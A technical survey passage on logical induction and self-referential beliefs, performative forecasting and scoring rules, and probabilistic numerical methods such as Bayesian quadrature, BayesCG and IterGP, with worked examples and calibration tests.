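The exception near the bounds allows for self-referential sentences. Let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Gödel's diagonal lemma, the standard tool for building self-referential sentences, guarantees that one exists for each n. Under the paradox-resistance theorem, the price Pₙ(χₙ) converges to the threshold p for any fixed rational p strictly between 0 and 1, so here it approaches 80 cents.

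If the price on day n is 70 cents, χₙ is true, and anyone who buys a share gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, χₙ is false, and anyone who sells a share keeps the 90 cents. If the price kept differing from 80 cents by at least some fixed amount, one of these traders could exploit the market, so the price must approach 80 cents.

Each χₙ is still either true or false, depending on whether its price is slightly below 80 cents. If nearly all the sentences were true, a trader could buy each one for about 80 cents and collect $1. Recurring unbiasedness rules this out, so the fraction of true sentences has to keep returning to about 80%. As far as any efficient test can detect, the price has an 80% chance of being just under the threshold and a 20% chance of not being under it. After day n, someone with enough computing power can determine whether χₙ is true by calculating the price to enough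 decimal places. If D reads the inductor's price for each day in turn, the threshold is one half, and the inductor's forecasts approach 50%. Their Brier score then approaches 0.25, the best possible against D.

The proof relies on traders having to use continuous strategies. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that accurate beliefs about oneself require something like this continuity. If traders could buy χₙ at every price below the threshold and sell it at every other price, no price would balance their orders. The restriction applies only to the traders, since χₙ itself has a sharp threshold. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* attributes the escape from paradox to probabilities, which let the reasoner settle on values between "true" and "false".

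### Later beliefs

The remaining theorems are about what the reasoner expects to believe once it has thought for longer. They use expected values as well as probabilities. Let X be a quantity that the axioms prove to have exactly one value, between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of its time budget that a certain program will use. The reasoner's expectation of X on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) Σ Pₙ("X > i/n"),

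where i runs from 0 to n − 1. On day 4, for example, it is the average of the probabilities that X exceeds 0, ¼, ½ and ¾.

Let m(n) be a day later than n. The theorem on expected future expectations states that, for any efficiently listed sequence of such quantities, the difference between

Eₙ(Xₙ) and Eₙ("E₍ₘ₍ₙ₎₎(Xₙ)")

converges to zero. The theorem called no expected net update is the same result for probabilities: Pₙ(φₙ) approaches the reasoner's expectation, on day n, of the price that φₙ will have on day m(n). Both require that a program can compute m(n) in time polynomial in m(n), so that a trader can recognise the later day when it arrives.

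The two numbers must agree because a trader could otherwise make a guaranteed profit. Suppose a share of φₙ costs 30 cents today, and a contract that pays the share's price on day m(n) sells for 40 cents. A trader can sell the contract and buy the share, then sell the share on day m(n) for exactly what it owes on the contract. It keeps the 10-cent difference whatever the later price is.

A reasoner can still expect to change its mind substantially. If it gives 30% to "this program outputs 0", it may expect a 25% chance of moving to 90% after more work and a 75% chance of moving to 10%, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. But it cannot consistently expect its probability to rise or fall on average. If it knows that it will be 90% sure tomorrow, it should be 90% sure today. This extends a rule of standard probability theory from beliefs that change through observation to beliefs that change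 through thinking. We can use the rule to check a system even without knowing the correct answers. If the system's confidence in its success regularly falls between the start and end of its work, it could have predicted the fall and started with a lower number.

The self-trust theorem adds that the reasoner defers to its later beliefs. Let sₙ be a smooth switch that is 0 if the price of φₙ on day m(n) is at most pₙ, and rises steadily to 1 as that price goes from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ. The sentences and the margins δₙ must be efficient to compute, and the thresholds pₙ may depend continuously on the prices. Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if not. Then, with an error that vanishes as n grows,

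Eₙ(1(φₙ) × sₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(sₙ).

Dividing by Eₙ(sₙ) shows that, roughly, the reasoner now gives φ at least probability p on the supposition that it will later give φ more than probability p. For example, it may think φ unlikely today and still give it at least 95% on the supposition that it will later be more than 95% sure. The division is safe only if Eₙ(sₙ) doesn't shrink to zero, because a tiny error can become large when divided by a tiny probability. The theorem is therefore of little use for changes of mind that the reasoner considers almost impossible.

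The switch is smooth because the reasoner should not always trust its later self. Let φₙ be true exactly when its own price on day m(n) is below 50 cents. Supposing that the later price is exactly 50 cents, φₙ is false, so the reasoner should give it a probability near zero. Supposing only that the later price is very close to 50 cents, the reasoner should give φₙ a probability of about one half. A theorem with a sharp threshold would be false, because it would require the reasoner to trust its later price in both cases.

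A logical inductor's confidence that its own axioms are consistent is similarly limited. If they are consistent, a search for a contradiction runs forever, but the axioms cannot prove this. As with other programs that run forever without a proof that they do, the inductor learns not to expect the search to finish within any computable length of time, but it never becomes certain that the search won't finish.

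All of these theorems, like the calibration results, describe only the limit. They also cover only later days of the same sequence of prices, so they don't justify trusting a redesigned successor. Demski and Garrabrant treat how to justify such trust as an open problem, because Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, prevents a reasoner from consistently trusting more powerful reasoners on the basis of proof alone.

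### When the forecast changes the outcome

Suppose f(q) is a system's chance of success once it knows that the forecast is q. A forecast is consistent if it remains correct after the system has seen it, which means that f(q) = q. If a system works harder when its prospects look poor, f(q) might be 0.9 − 0.6q. A forecast of 90% then lowers the chance of success to 36%, and a forecast of 20% raises it to 78%. The only consistent forecast is 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625. The program D, which does exactly the opposite of its forecast, is an extreme case. Its f(q) is 1 when q is below one half and 0 otherwise, so it has no consistent forecast.

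If f is continuous, at least one forecast q satisfies f(q) = q, because f(q) − q is at least 0 at q = 0 and at most 0 at q = 1, so it must equal 0 somewhere. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to reach the same conclusion for forecasts over more than two outcomes. The theorem also guarantees that the prices used in logical induction exist. If there is a constant c < 1 such that any change in the forecast changes f by at most c times as much, there is exactly one solution.

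Randomness can remove a jump. Suppose D reads its forecast through a noisy channel that adds an error drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1. Its chance of outputting 1 then falls steadily from 100% at a forecast of 40% to zero at a forecast of 60%, so a forecast of 50% is consistent. The logical inductor works without real randomness, because its prices land above or below the threshold in a way that no efficient trader can predict.

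A consistent forecast can still be a bad one to make. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. If

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

then forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all consistent. The newspaper would be perfectly calibrated whether it always said 10% or always said 90%, but the second policy would cause nine times as many runs. The Brier score does not favour the safer policy, since its expected value is 0.09 in both cases.

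Rewarding accuracy may not produce a consistent forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models self-fulfilling forecasts with the formula f(q) = αq + (1 − α)p, where f(q) is the chance of the event after a forecast of q, p is its chance without the forecast's influence, and α is the strength of that influence. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the only consistent forecast is 30%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21. The expected score for any forecast q is 0.15 + 0.2q, which is lowest, and therefore best, at q = 0. A forecaster who cares only about the score will therefore forecast 0%, and the event will happen 15% of the time.

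Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem, not just the Brier score. A rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts cannot affect outcomes. For every such rule, there are cases in which exactly one forecast is consistent but another scores better. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to a consistent one, provided there is a known limit on how strongly outcomes respond to the forecast. These rules penalize errors enormously more at some probabilities than at others, and no rule can achieve the same with three or more outcomes.

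A safer method is to treat the system's last response as fixed, forecast that response, and repeat. For f(q) = 0.9 − 0.6q, starting from 90%, the next forecasts are 36%, 68%, 49% and 61%, converging to 56.25%. In the bank example, forecasts that start below 60% move towards 10%, and those that start above it move towards 90%. The method finds a consistent forecast without selecting for a particular outcome, but the starting forecast determines how many banks fail.

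Oesterheld and colleagues also show that prediction markets produce nearly consistent forecasts if each trader is small. A related reason keeps a logical inductor from gaming its score. It could make every χₙ true by pricing them all at 79.9 cents, which would give it a Brier score of about 0.04 instead of the 0.16 it gets when four fifths of them are true. But traders would then buy every share and profit without limit.

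### Acting on a self-prediction

Even an accurate self-prediction may be a poor guide to action. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If the agent is certain it will take the $10, it assigns probability zero to taking the $5. The usual formula for what would happen if it took the $5 divides by that probability, giving 0/0.

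An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. Suppose it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds one with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. One such statement, S, is "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the $5. The first half of S would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can prove all of this, so it can prove that S is true if S is provable. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It has predicted its own behaviour correctly, and more thinking would not change its choice.

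Logical induction does not solve this problem, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantees for beliefs about what would follow from a false statement. They are somewhat optimistic, because the reasoner has to take the statement seriously until it is disproved, so its beliefs about what would follow are probably sensible until then. Before the proof of Fermat's last theorem, for example, mathematicians could say a good deal about what its failure would imply. But once the reasoner is nearly certain that it will not take an action, the theorems do not ensure that its beliefs about the action's consequences are reasonable.

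Experience may not correct such beliefs either. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that wrongly considers an action bad will avoid it, and may never get the feedback that would reveal the mistake. For example, if a system hands over every task it expects to fail, its record will contain no evidence about whether it would have succeeded.

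## How numerical methods can return beliefs about an unfinished answer

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical claims of every kind, but its theorems guarantee nothing about the probabilities on any given day. Probabilistic numerics addresses a much narrower class of questions, such as the value of an integral or the solution of a system of equations, but its methods can give a complete probability distribution over the answer after any amount of computation.

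*A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (Oates and Sullivan, 2019) traces the idea to Henri Poincaré, who in 1896 modelled an unknown function as a power series with normally distributed coefficients and asked for its probable value at a new point, given its values at n others. In 1959 Al'bert Sul'din treated a function as a random path and showed that the trapezoidal rule, which joins the computed points with straight lines and takes the area underneath, estimates its integral with the smallest mean squared error. Mike Larkin took the decisive step in 1972 by making the whole distribution the output of the computation. In 1988 Persi Diaconis returned to Sul'din's result and asked which other standard methods have a similar interpretation. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) brought these results together in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, which they described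 as a call to arms.

### Information and belief

Hennig and colleagues use the function exp(−sin²(3x) − x²) as an example. A computer can evaluate it at any x in nanoseconds, but its integral has no simple formula. Computing the integral exactly would in principle require infinitely many evaluations, so the computation is still unfinished after any finite number of them.

Cockayne, Oates and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods*, give a general definition. Let u be the unknown object, here the function, and let Q(u) be the quantity of interest, here its integral. A probabilistic numerical method consists of two maps:

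- The information operator Y turns u into the finite list of values that the method computes about it, y = Y(u). For an integral, this might be u(t₁), …, u(tₙ).
- The belief update B takes a prior distribution μ for u, together with the list y, and returns a distribution B(μ, y) for Q(u).

An ordinary numerical method is the special case in which B ignores the prior and puts all the probability on one answer.

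The method is Bayesian if B(μ, y) is exactly the distribution of Q(u) under μ, conditional on Y(u) = y. Once the prior and the values to compute are fixed, only one output meets this condition. The textbook form of Bayes' rule cannot always produce that output, because the computed values contain no measurement error. The prior usually gives any exact list of values a probability of zero, so the rule would divide by zero. Cockayne and colleagues use a more general definition of conditional probability that covers this case.

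The distribution represents what someone who has seen only y does not know about u, so u itself does not have to be random, just as a digit of π is not random.

### An integral with an error bar

Suppose we want the integral of u from a to b and have computed u at the points a = t₁ < t₂ < … < t_J = b. As a prior, we model u(t) − u(a) as a standard Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over an interval of length h is normal with mean 0 and variance h. Its changes over non-overlapping intervals are independent.

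Because the changes are independent, once we know the values at two neighbouring points, our beliefs about the path u between them don't depend on the rest of it. Between the points, u is a Brownian bridge, a random path with both ends fixed. Its mean is the straight line joining the two values. If the points are a distance h apart, the covariance between its heights at distances s and t from the left point, for s ≤ t, is s(h − t)/h.

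The area under the straight line is h times the average of the two values. The variance of the area is the double integral of the covariance:

2 ∫₀ʰ ∫₀ᵗ s(h − t)/h ds dt = ∫₀ʰ t²(h − t)/h dt = h³/3 − h³/4 = h³/12.

The bridges are independent of each other, so their means and variances add up. The integral therefore has a normal distribution with

mean = Σ ½ (u(tⱼ) + u(tⱼ₊₁))(tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ),

variance = (1/12) Σ (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ)³.

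The mean is the trapezoidal rule. Cockayne and colleagues point out that the mean of a Bayesian method always minimises the expected squared error under the prior, which helps explain why these means are often familiar methods.

Let u(t) = t² on the interval from 0 to 1, where the true integral is ⅓. With a step of 0.25, the estimate is 0.25 × (0/2 + 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.5625 + 1/2) = 0.34375. The variance is 4 × 0.25³/12 ≈ 0.0052, so the standard deviation is 0.072.

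| Step | Estimate | True error | Stated standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.34375 | 0.0104 | 0.072 | 6.9 |
| 0.125 | 0.33594 | 0.0026 | 0.036 | 13.9 |

The error bar is too wide, and it becomes wider relative to the error with more computation. With step h, the error is h²/6 and the standard deviation is h/√12, so halving the step divides the error by four but the standard deviation only by two. This happens because Brownian paths are much rougher than t². Midway between two points 0.25 apart, a Brownian path is typically about 0.25 from the straight line joining its values at those points, while t² is only about 0.016 from its own line.

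The same prior can also make the error bar far too narrow. *Probabilistic Integration* (Briol, Oates and colleagues, 2017) points out that the variance depends on the prior and on where the method evaluates the function, but not on the values it finds there. For 100t² with a step of 0.25, the standard deviation is still 0.072, but the error is 1.04, more than 14 times as large.

One remedy is to multiply the prior variance by an unknown scale and estimate the scale from the computed values. With a Brownian prior, Briol and colleagues' formula amounts to multiplying the variance by the average of (change in u)²/h over the steps. For t² and a step of 0.25, this average is 0.328, which reduces the width of the error bar from 0.072 to 0.041. The normal distribution also becomes a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails. For 100t² the width becomes 4.1, so the error is no longer surprising.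 But rescaling does not make the prior's paths any smoother. Halving the step to 0.125 reduces the width for t² to 0.0147 but raises the ratio of width to error from 4.0 to 5.6.

A smoother prior gets at the cause. The derivation extends to any Gaussian process, meaning a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. If the prior has mean zero and covariance k(s, t), the integral has a normal distribution with

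mean = zᵀK⁻¹y and variance = z₀ − zᵀK⁻¹z,

where K is the matrix with entries k(tᵢ, tⱼ), zᵢ is the integral of k(t, tᵢ) over t, and z₀ is the integral of k over both its arguments. Hennig and colleagues tried a very smooth prior on exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), and the stated error shrank at roughly the same rate as the actual one. They then integrated a rough function drawn from the trapezoidal rule's own prior. There the trapezoidal rule's error bars were well calibrated, while the smooth prior was strongly overconfident.

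Because the variance doesn't depend on the function's values, we can calculate it before evaluating the function and use it to plan the computation. Under the Brownian prior, equally spaced points give the smallest variance for a given number of steps, and getting the standard deviation below 0.01 takes 29 steps. Savage wanted a theory that could include the effort of thinking, and this partly provides one, since we can compare the computation that more steps require with the precision we expect from them. But the plan may be inaccurate if the prior doesn't suit the function. For t², five steps are enough to bring the true error below 0.01.

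Oates and Sullivan say the probabilistic approach is meant for problems in which reaching an accurate answer takes more computation than working out how uncertain a rough one is. They say this in reply to numerical analysts who, they report, wonder why anyone would use it when a standard routine can keep refining its answer until its error estimate falls below a tolerance, and for t² the analysts are clearly right.

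### Stopping a linear solver early

Large systems of linear equations are often problems of this kind. Physical simulations can produce systems with billions of unknowns. Elimination gives no useful answer if stopped halfway, so people use iterative methods, which improve an estimate step by step. The conjugate gradient method (CG) is a standard one. *A Bayesian Conjugate-Gradient Method* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2018) presents BayesCG, a version of CG that returns a probability distribution over the solution whenever it stops.

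Write the system as Ax* = b, where A is a known invertible matrix, b is a known vector and x* is the vector of d unknowns. The prior for x* is normal with mean x₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀. At each step, the method picks a search direction s, a list of weights for adding the equations together. The combined equation is sᵀAx* = sᵀb, and the method can compute its right-hand side without knowing x*. If the m directions so far are the columns of a matrix S, the distribution for x* is normal with mean and covariance

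xₘ = x₀ + Σ₀AᵀS Λ⁻¹ Sᵀ(b − Ax₀),

Σₘ = Σ₀ − Σ₀AᵀS Λ⁻¹ SᵀAΣ₀,

where Λ = SᵀAΣ₀AᵀS. The first direction is the residual b − Ax₀, the amount by which the starting guess fails to satisfy the equations. Each later direction is the current residual minus its overlap with the previous direction. With suitable scaling, this makes Λ the identity matrix, so there is no second system to solve.

For example, the equations 2x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ + 3x₂ = 4 have the solution x₁ = x₂ = 1. Suppose the prior treats the unknowns as independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first residual is (3, 4), so BayesCG adds three times the first equation to four times the second. This gives 10x₁ + 15x₂ = 25, or 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 5. The new mean is (0.77, 1.15), with standard deviations of 0.83 and 0.55. The only remaining uncertainty is where the solution lies on the line 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 5, which a second step determines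 exactly.

In general, Cockayne and colleagues prove that

tr(ΣₘΣ₀⁻¹) = d − m.

The left-hand side is the total remaining variance, measured in units of the prior variance. It starts at d and falls by exactly one with each step, however easy or hard the equations are. The error of the mean often falls much faster. Relative to its starting size, it is at most

2 × ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵐ,

where κ is the condition number of Σ₀AᵀA, a measure of how difficult the system is for such methods. With 1,000 unknowns and κ = 9, the error after 20 steps is less than two millionths of what it was at the start. The total variance has fallen only from 1,000 to 980, so the typical stated error is just 1% smaller than before the method began.

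Part of the gap arises because the directions BayesCG picks depend on b. Since b depends on the solution, the directions carry information about the answer. In the small example, the first direction was b itself. The formulas leave this information out because they treat the directions as fixed in advance. Sullivan (2019), in *Comments on the article "A Bayesian conjugate gradient method"*, therefore describes the procedure as only approximately Bayesian. *BayesCG As An Uncertainty Aware Version of CG* (2020) criticises the versions available at the time for requiring a lot of computation and being inaccurate about uncertainty, and proposes a more efficient one.

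If A is symmetric and positive definite, x₀ = 0 and the prior covariance is A⁻¹, the mean of BayesCG is exactly the ordinary CG estimate. In this sense, someone who runs CG is already acting on a particular prior belief. *Learning to Solve Related Linear Systems* (2025) calls this prior impractical in general, because the covariance formula then requires A⁻¹, and anyone who had A⁻¹ could solve the system immediately. There are exceptions, including a common problem in statistics.

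### Limited data and limited computation

Gaussian processes are widely used to learn a function from noisy measurements. With n measurements, the exact calculation requires solving a system of n equations, and the work grows as n³. For large datasets, people use approximations but usually report the uncertainty as if they had done the full calculation. *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues, 2022) presents IterGP, a family of methods that includes the uncertainty from the unfinished computation.

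Let K̂ be the matrix of prior covariances between the measurements, including noise, and let k(x, X) be the list of covariances between the function's value at x and each measurement. The full calculation needs K̂⁻¹. IterGP treats the solution of the n equations as unknown, with prior covariance K̂⁻¹, and learns about it through search directions, as BayesCG does. After i steps it has an approximation Cᵢ = S(SᵀK̂S)⁻¹Sᵀ to the inverse. The variance of the function's value at x is then

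[k(x, x) − k(x, X) K̂⁻¹ k(X, x)] + [k(x, X)(K̂⁻¹ − Cᵢ) k(X, x)].

The left bracket is the uncertainty due to limited data, which would remain even with unlimited computing power. The right bracket is the uncertainty due to unfinished computation, which shrinks to zero as i approaches n. Each bracket contains the inverse that nobody can afford to compute, but in the sum it cancels, leaving

k(x, x) − k(x, X) Cᵢ k(X, x).

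The total is therefore practical to compute even though its two parts are not. The work of computing the total grows as n²i, which is much less than n³ if the method stops early.

Suppose someone measures a single quantity four times, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1. Using all four measurements, the variance is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If there is time to process only one, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, of which 0.2 is due to limited data and 0.3 to unfinished computation. The formula treats an unprocessed measurement as if it had never been made. The variance also depends on which computation is chosen. A single step with the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), which adds up the four measurements, reduces it to 0.2.

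Wenger and colleagues prove that the combined variance, plus the noise variance, gives a tight worst-case bound on the squared error at any new point. The bound is relative to the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness under the chosen prior, and applies only to functions with a finite norm. Since the norm is usually unknown, users still depend on choosing a suitable prior.

The researchers also tested IterGP on standard datasets with between 5,287 and 57,247 training points. They compared it with SVGP, a popular approximation that summarises the data through a small set of reference points and can understate the uncertainty between them. With the same reference points, IterGP predicted better on every dataset and also did better on a score that penalises badly judged uncertainty, even though the researchers had tuned the settings for SVGP. But SVGP needs much less computation,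 which grows only in proportion to the number of training points. IterGP made the same predictions as a standard implementation based on CG, and had almost the same score, with half the computation.

### Passing uncertainty along a chain of computations

One numerical method often supplies the input to another. A climate model, for example, combines many approximate solutions of coupled equations. Hennig and colleagues observe that the usual error estimates are used mainly to decide when a routine should stop, and that other algorithms can't take them as input. If the first method instead returns a probability distribution over its answer, the second method can use it. The simplest way is to draw a possible answer from the distribution, run the second method on it, and repeat many times. The spread of the final results then includes the uncertainty from both stages, and standard statistical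 techniques can estimate how much each stage contributes, and therefore where extra computation would help most.

A chain of Bayesian methods can produce the wrong final distribution. Cockayne and colleagues give a sufficient condition for it to be right, which they call coherence. Under the prior, the quantity each stage estimates must be independent of everything else earlier in the chain, given that stage's direct inputs. If this holds, a chain of Bayesian methods gives the same distribution as a single Bayesian method with access to all the computed values.

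They illustrate the condition by splitting an integral from 0 to 1 between two computers, one for each half. Both computers have the function's value at 0.5, but their other values come only from their own half. This works with a Brownian prior because the two halves of the path are independent once the value at 0.5 is known. For t² with a step of 0.25, the estimates are 0.046875 and 0.296875, each with a variance of 0.0026. Adding the estimates gives 0.34375, and adding the variances gives a standard deviation of 0.072, both the same as before.

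If the prior models the function's slope, rather than the function itself, as a Brownian motion, the split fails. Values just to the right of 0.5 are then evidence about the slope at 0.5, which affects the integral on the left. The left-hand computer therefore lacks relevant information, and adding the two variances wrongly treats the errors as independent. Cockayne and colleagues solve this by giving both computers the slope at 0.5 as well as the value. Still smoother priors require higher derivatives too. Needing derivatives is awkward because the error bars for t² called for a smoother prior.

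The theorem also requires each method in the chain to be Bayesian, and most probabilistic solvers for differential equations are not. *On the Bayesian Solution of Differential Equations* (Wang, Cockayne and Oates, 2018) explains why. For the equation dy/dx = y with y(0) = 1, a solver that takes a step of 0.5 estimates y(0.5) as 1.5, then computes the slope at that point, which is also 1.5. The true solution's slope at x = 0.5 is about 1.65. The solver has computed the slope at a point that is not on the solution curve, so no information operator applied to the true solution would produce that value. Many solvers make the approximation of treating such values as noisy observations of the true slope. Wang and colleagues constructed a strictly Bayesian solver for equations with enough symmetry to turn them into integrals, but it takes much longer to run, and they present it as a proof of concept.

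Software for building such chains already exists. In *ProbNum*, Wenger, Krämer and colleagues (2021) describe a Python library whose solvers for integrals, linear systems and differential equations all return distributions. They call it an initial step towards passing uncertainty through chains of computations. Some of its differential equation solvers are of the approximate kind, so users can build chains that the theorem does not cover.

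## Whether the error bars of numerical methods pass calibration tests

Testing whether a numerical method is calibrated takes many problems, because each problem has one fixed answer and the method usually gives one distribution for it. The tester has to decide where those problems come from, whereas a forecaster of yes-or-no events can count how many forecasts come true. For the integral of t², for example, the trapezoidal rule's error bar was about seven times the actual error. This alone doesn't show that the rule is miscalibrated, because the mean of a calibrated normal distribution is that close to the truth, relative to the error bar, about 11% of the time.

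Cockayne, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated*, take the problems from the method's own prior. Their test has four steps:

1. Draw a true answer θ from the prior μ₀.
2. Compute the values y that the method would have about this answer.
3. Give y to the method, which returns a distribution μ(μ₀, y).
4. Record the percentile of θ in that distribution, meaning the probability that the distribution gives to values no greater than θ.

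If the answer is a vector or a curve, the tester picks a numerical summary f(θ), such as the curve's final height, and records its percentile. The method is strongly calibrated if, for every suitable summary f, the percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1. Its 90% intervals then contain the truth in 90% of problems. If the histogram of percentiles is U-shaped, the truth lies in the tails too often and the method is overconfident. A hump in the middle means the error bars are too wide.

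A Bayesian method passes this test because, given y, the true answer has the distribution that the method reports. It still passes if it uses only part of the information in y, so stopping early need not harm calibration. But a method that does not use y at all and returns the prior also passes, like the forecaster who says 40% for every problem. Cockayne and colleagues therefore warn that calibration alone does not justify using a method. The method should also be statistically efficient, meaning that it should extract as much information as possible from y.

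### A weaker test

Computing percentiles requires the output's cumulative distribution function, which some methods cannot supply. Weak calibration needs only samples. For each problem, the tester draws one value from the method's output, and the method is weakly calibrated if these values, taken over all problems, follow the prior:

∬ μ(μ₀, y) dP_θ(y) dμ₀(θ) = μ₀,

where P_θ is the distribution of y when the true answer is θ. Every strongly calibrated method is also weakly calibrated, but the reverse is false.

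Cockayne and colleagues give the example of "mirror Bayes". Suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and y is θ plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The correct output is a normal distribution with mean y/2 and variance ½. Mirror Bayes flips the sign of y first, so its output has mean −y/2 and the same variance. When y is 2, its output is centred on −1 instead of 1. Over many problems, −y/2 has variance ½, and sampling from the output adds another ½, so the samples follow the prior and mirror Bayes passes the weak test. But its error, θ + y/2, has variance 2.5, five times the stated variance, and its 95% intervals contain θ only 62% of the time.

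### Solvers with default priors

Most numerical methods come with a default prior rather than one chosen for the problem at hand. Hennig and colleagues showed with two integrals that the same prior can give sensible error bars for one function and strongly overconfident ones for another, though two examples are too few to show how often this happens.

Cockayne and colleagues ran a larger test on five probabilistic solvers for differential equations. They drew 100 sets of parameters for a model of predator and prey populations and recorded the percentiles of the two true populations at the final time. The test clearly rejected strong calibration for both populations with four of the solvers, and for one population with the fifth, which searches exhaustively for good settings of its prior. Some solvers were overconfident and others underconfident. The weak test rejected none of the solvers.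 Since the researchers tried only one configuration of each solver in the strong test, the results reflect default settings more than the solvers' best performance.

Passing the test with 100 problems would also have been limited evidence of calibration. The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of percentiles that fall below a given value and the share expected to. With 100 problems, the test rejects calibration at the usual 5% significance level only if this gap exceeds about 0.13. Error bars that are 20% too narrow produce a gap of about 0.05, which the test will usually miss with 100 problems but detect with 1,000.

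### Why BayesCG fails on its own prior

BayesCG, the probabilistic version of the conjugate gradient method (CG), is miscalibrated even on problems drawn from its prior. When it solves Ax* = b, its search directions depend on b, but its formulas don't account for this. If it starts from zero, the first value it computes is bᵀb, which is quadratic in the unknown solution x* because b = Ax*. Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2025) point out in *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* that the later values are quadratic too, while the formulas for updating a normal distribution are exact only for values that are linear in x*.

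In an extreme case, A is the identity matrix, so each of 100 equations states the value of one unknown. If each unknown has a prior variance of 1, BayesCG finds the exact solution in one step but still gives a total variance of 99. That variance would have been correct if the search directions had been fixed in advance, because the step would have revealed only one combination of the unknowns.

Strong calibration is hard to apply to BayesCG. After m steps, its output covers only some of the directions in which the solution could vary, and these directions change with the solution. Vyas, Hegde and Cockayne (2025), in *Randomised Postiterations for Calibrated BayesCG*, use a weaker criterion based on the statistic

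Z = (xₘ − x*)ᵀ Σₘ† (xₘ − x*),

where xₘ and Σₘ are the mean and covariance of the output, and Σₘ† is the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σₘ only in directions where it is not zero. Z adds up the squared errors in the d − m directions that are still uncertain, each divided by its stated variance. The method is χ²-calibrated if, over solutions drawn from the prior, Z follows the chi-squared distribution with d − m degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of d − m squared independent standard normal variables, with mean d − m and standard deviation √(2(d − m)). In the identity example, Z should be about 99, give or take 14, and it is always 0.

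The criterion can miss serious faults. When there is one uncertain direction, an estimate that is always too low could still pass, because squaring the error removes its sign.

One attempt to correct the width of the error bars, in *BayesCG As An Uncertainty Aware Version of CG*, sets the prior variances from the run itself. If CG ran for all d steps, it would reach the solution as a sum,

x* = x₀ + ψ₁v₁ + ψ₂v₂ + … + ψ_d v_d,

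where vᵢ is the suitably scaled search direction of step i and ψᵢ is the distance moved along it. After m steps, the error consists of the terms from m + 1 to d. The so-called Krylov prior gives the coefficient of each vᵢ a variance of ψᵢ², which is exactly the squared error in that direction. Therefore

Z = Σ ψᵢ²/ψᵢ² = d − m,

with the sum running over i from m + 1 to d. The total stated variance now matches the squared error, but Z is the same for every problem, so it cannot follow a chi-squared distribution. With 95 uncertain directions, Z should vary with a standard deviation of about 14, and it does not vary at all.

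Treating the remaining errors as independent can cause overconfidence. If four of them each change a quantity by 1 in the same direction, the total error is 4, but the error bar has a standard deviation of only 2.

### Repairing BayesCG with noise

Vyas and colleagues repair the method by adding random noise to its estimate. After the m steps that produce the estimate, the solver keeps going. An ordinary CG step would add αₖsₖ, where sₖ is the search direction and αₖ the step length. The randomised version adds

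αₖ(1 + zₖ)sₖ,

where zₖ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The step removes the error in that direction, and the noise puts back a random error with the stated variance. Each term of Z is now zₖ², so Z has the required chi-squared distribution.

They tested the repair on 10,000 problems with 100 unknowns, drawn from the prior. The solver fixed its estimate once the residual had fallen to 10% of the size of b, and used the later steps only for the error bar. The histogram of percentiles was U-shaped without the noise and looked uniform with it, provided the later steps continued until the residual was 0.001% of the size of b. When they stopped at 1%, the method was overconfident again, though less so than without the noise. A solver that stops early gives zero probability to errors in the directions it has not explored, and those errors still matter at 1%.

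The repair also wastes accuracy. In the norm that CG minimises, the expected squared error of the noisy estimate equals the squared error after m steps, so the later steps improve only the error bar. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead use the better estimate from the later steps without an error bar, but they argue that calibration matters more than accuracy in some applications. In their example, they infer a property of a porous material from four simulated measurements, which requires solving systems with 475 unknowns. With loose tolerances, ordinary CG and the version without noise both gave biased results. The randomised version was less biased and gave a wider distribution, with more probability near the true value.

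The amount of noise does not affect calibration, as long as the stated variance matches it. A much noisier estimate would pass the same test but be much less useful.

### Solvers that are calibrated by design

A different approach is to start from a solver whose steps do not depend on the solution in this way. Many older iterative methods have the form xᵢ = Gx₀ + c after i steps, where the matrix G depends on A but not on b. If such a method starts at the exact solution, it stays there, so x* = Gx* + c. Subtracting the two equations gives

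xᵢ − x* = G(x₀ − x*).

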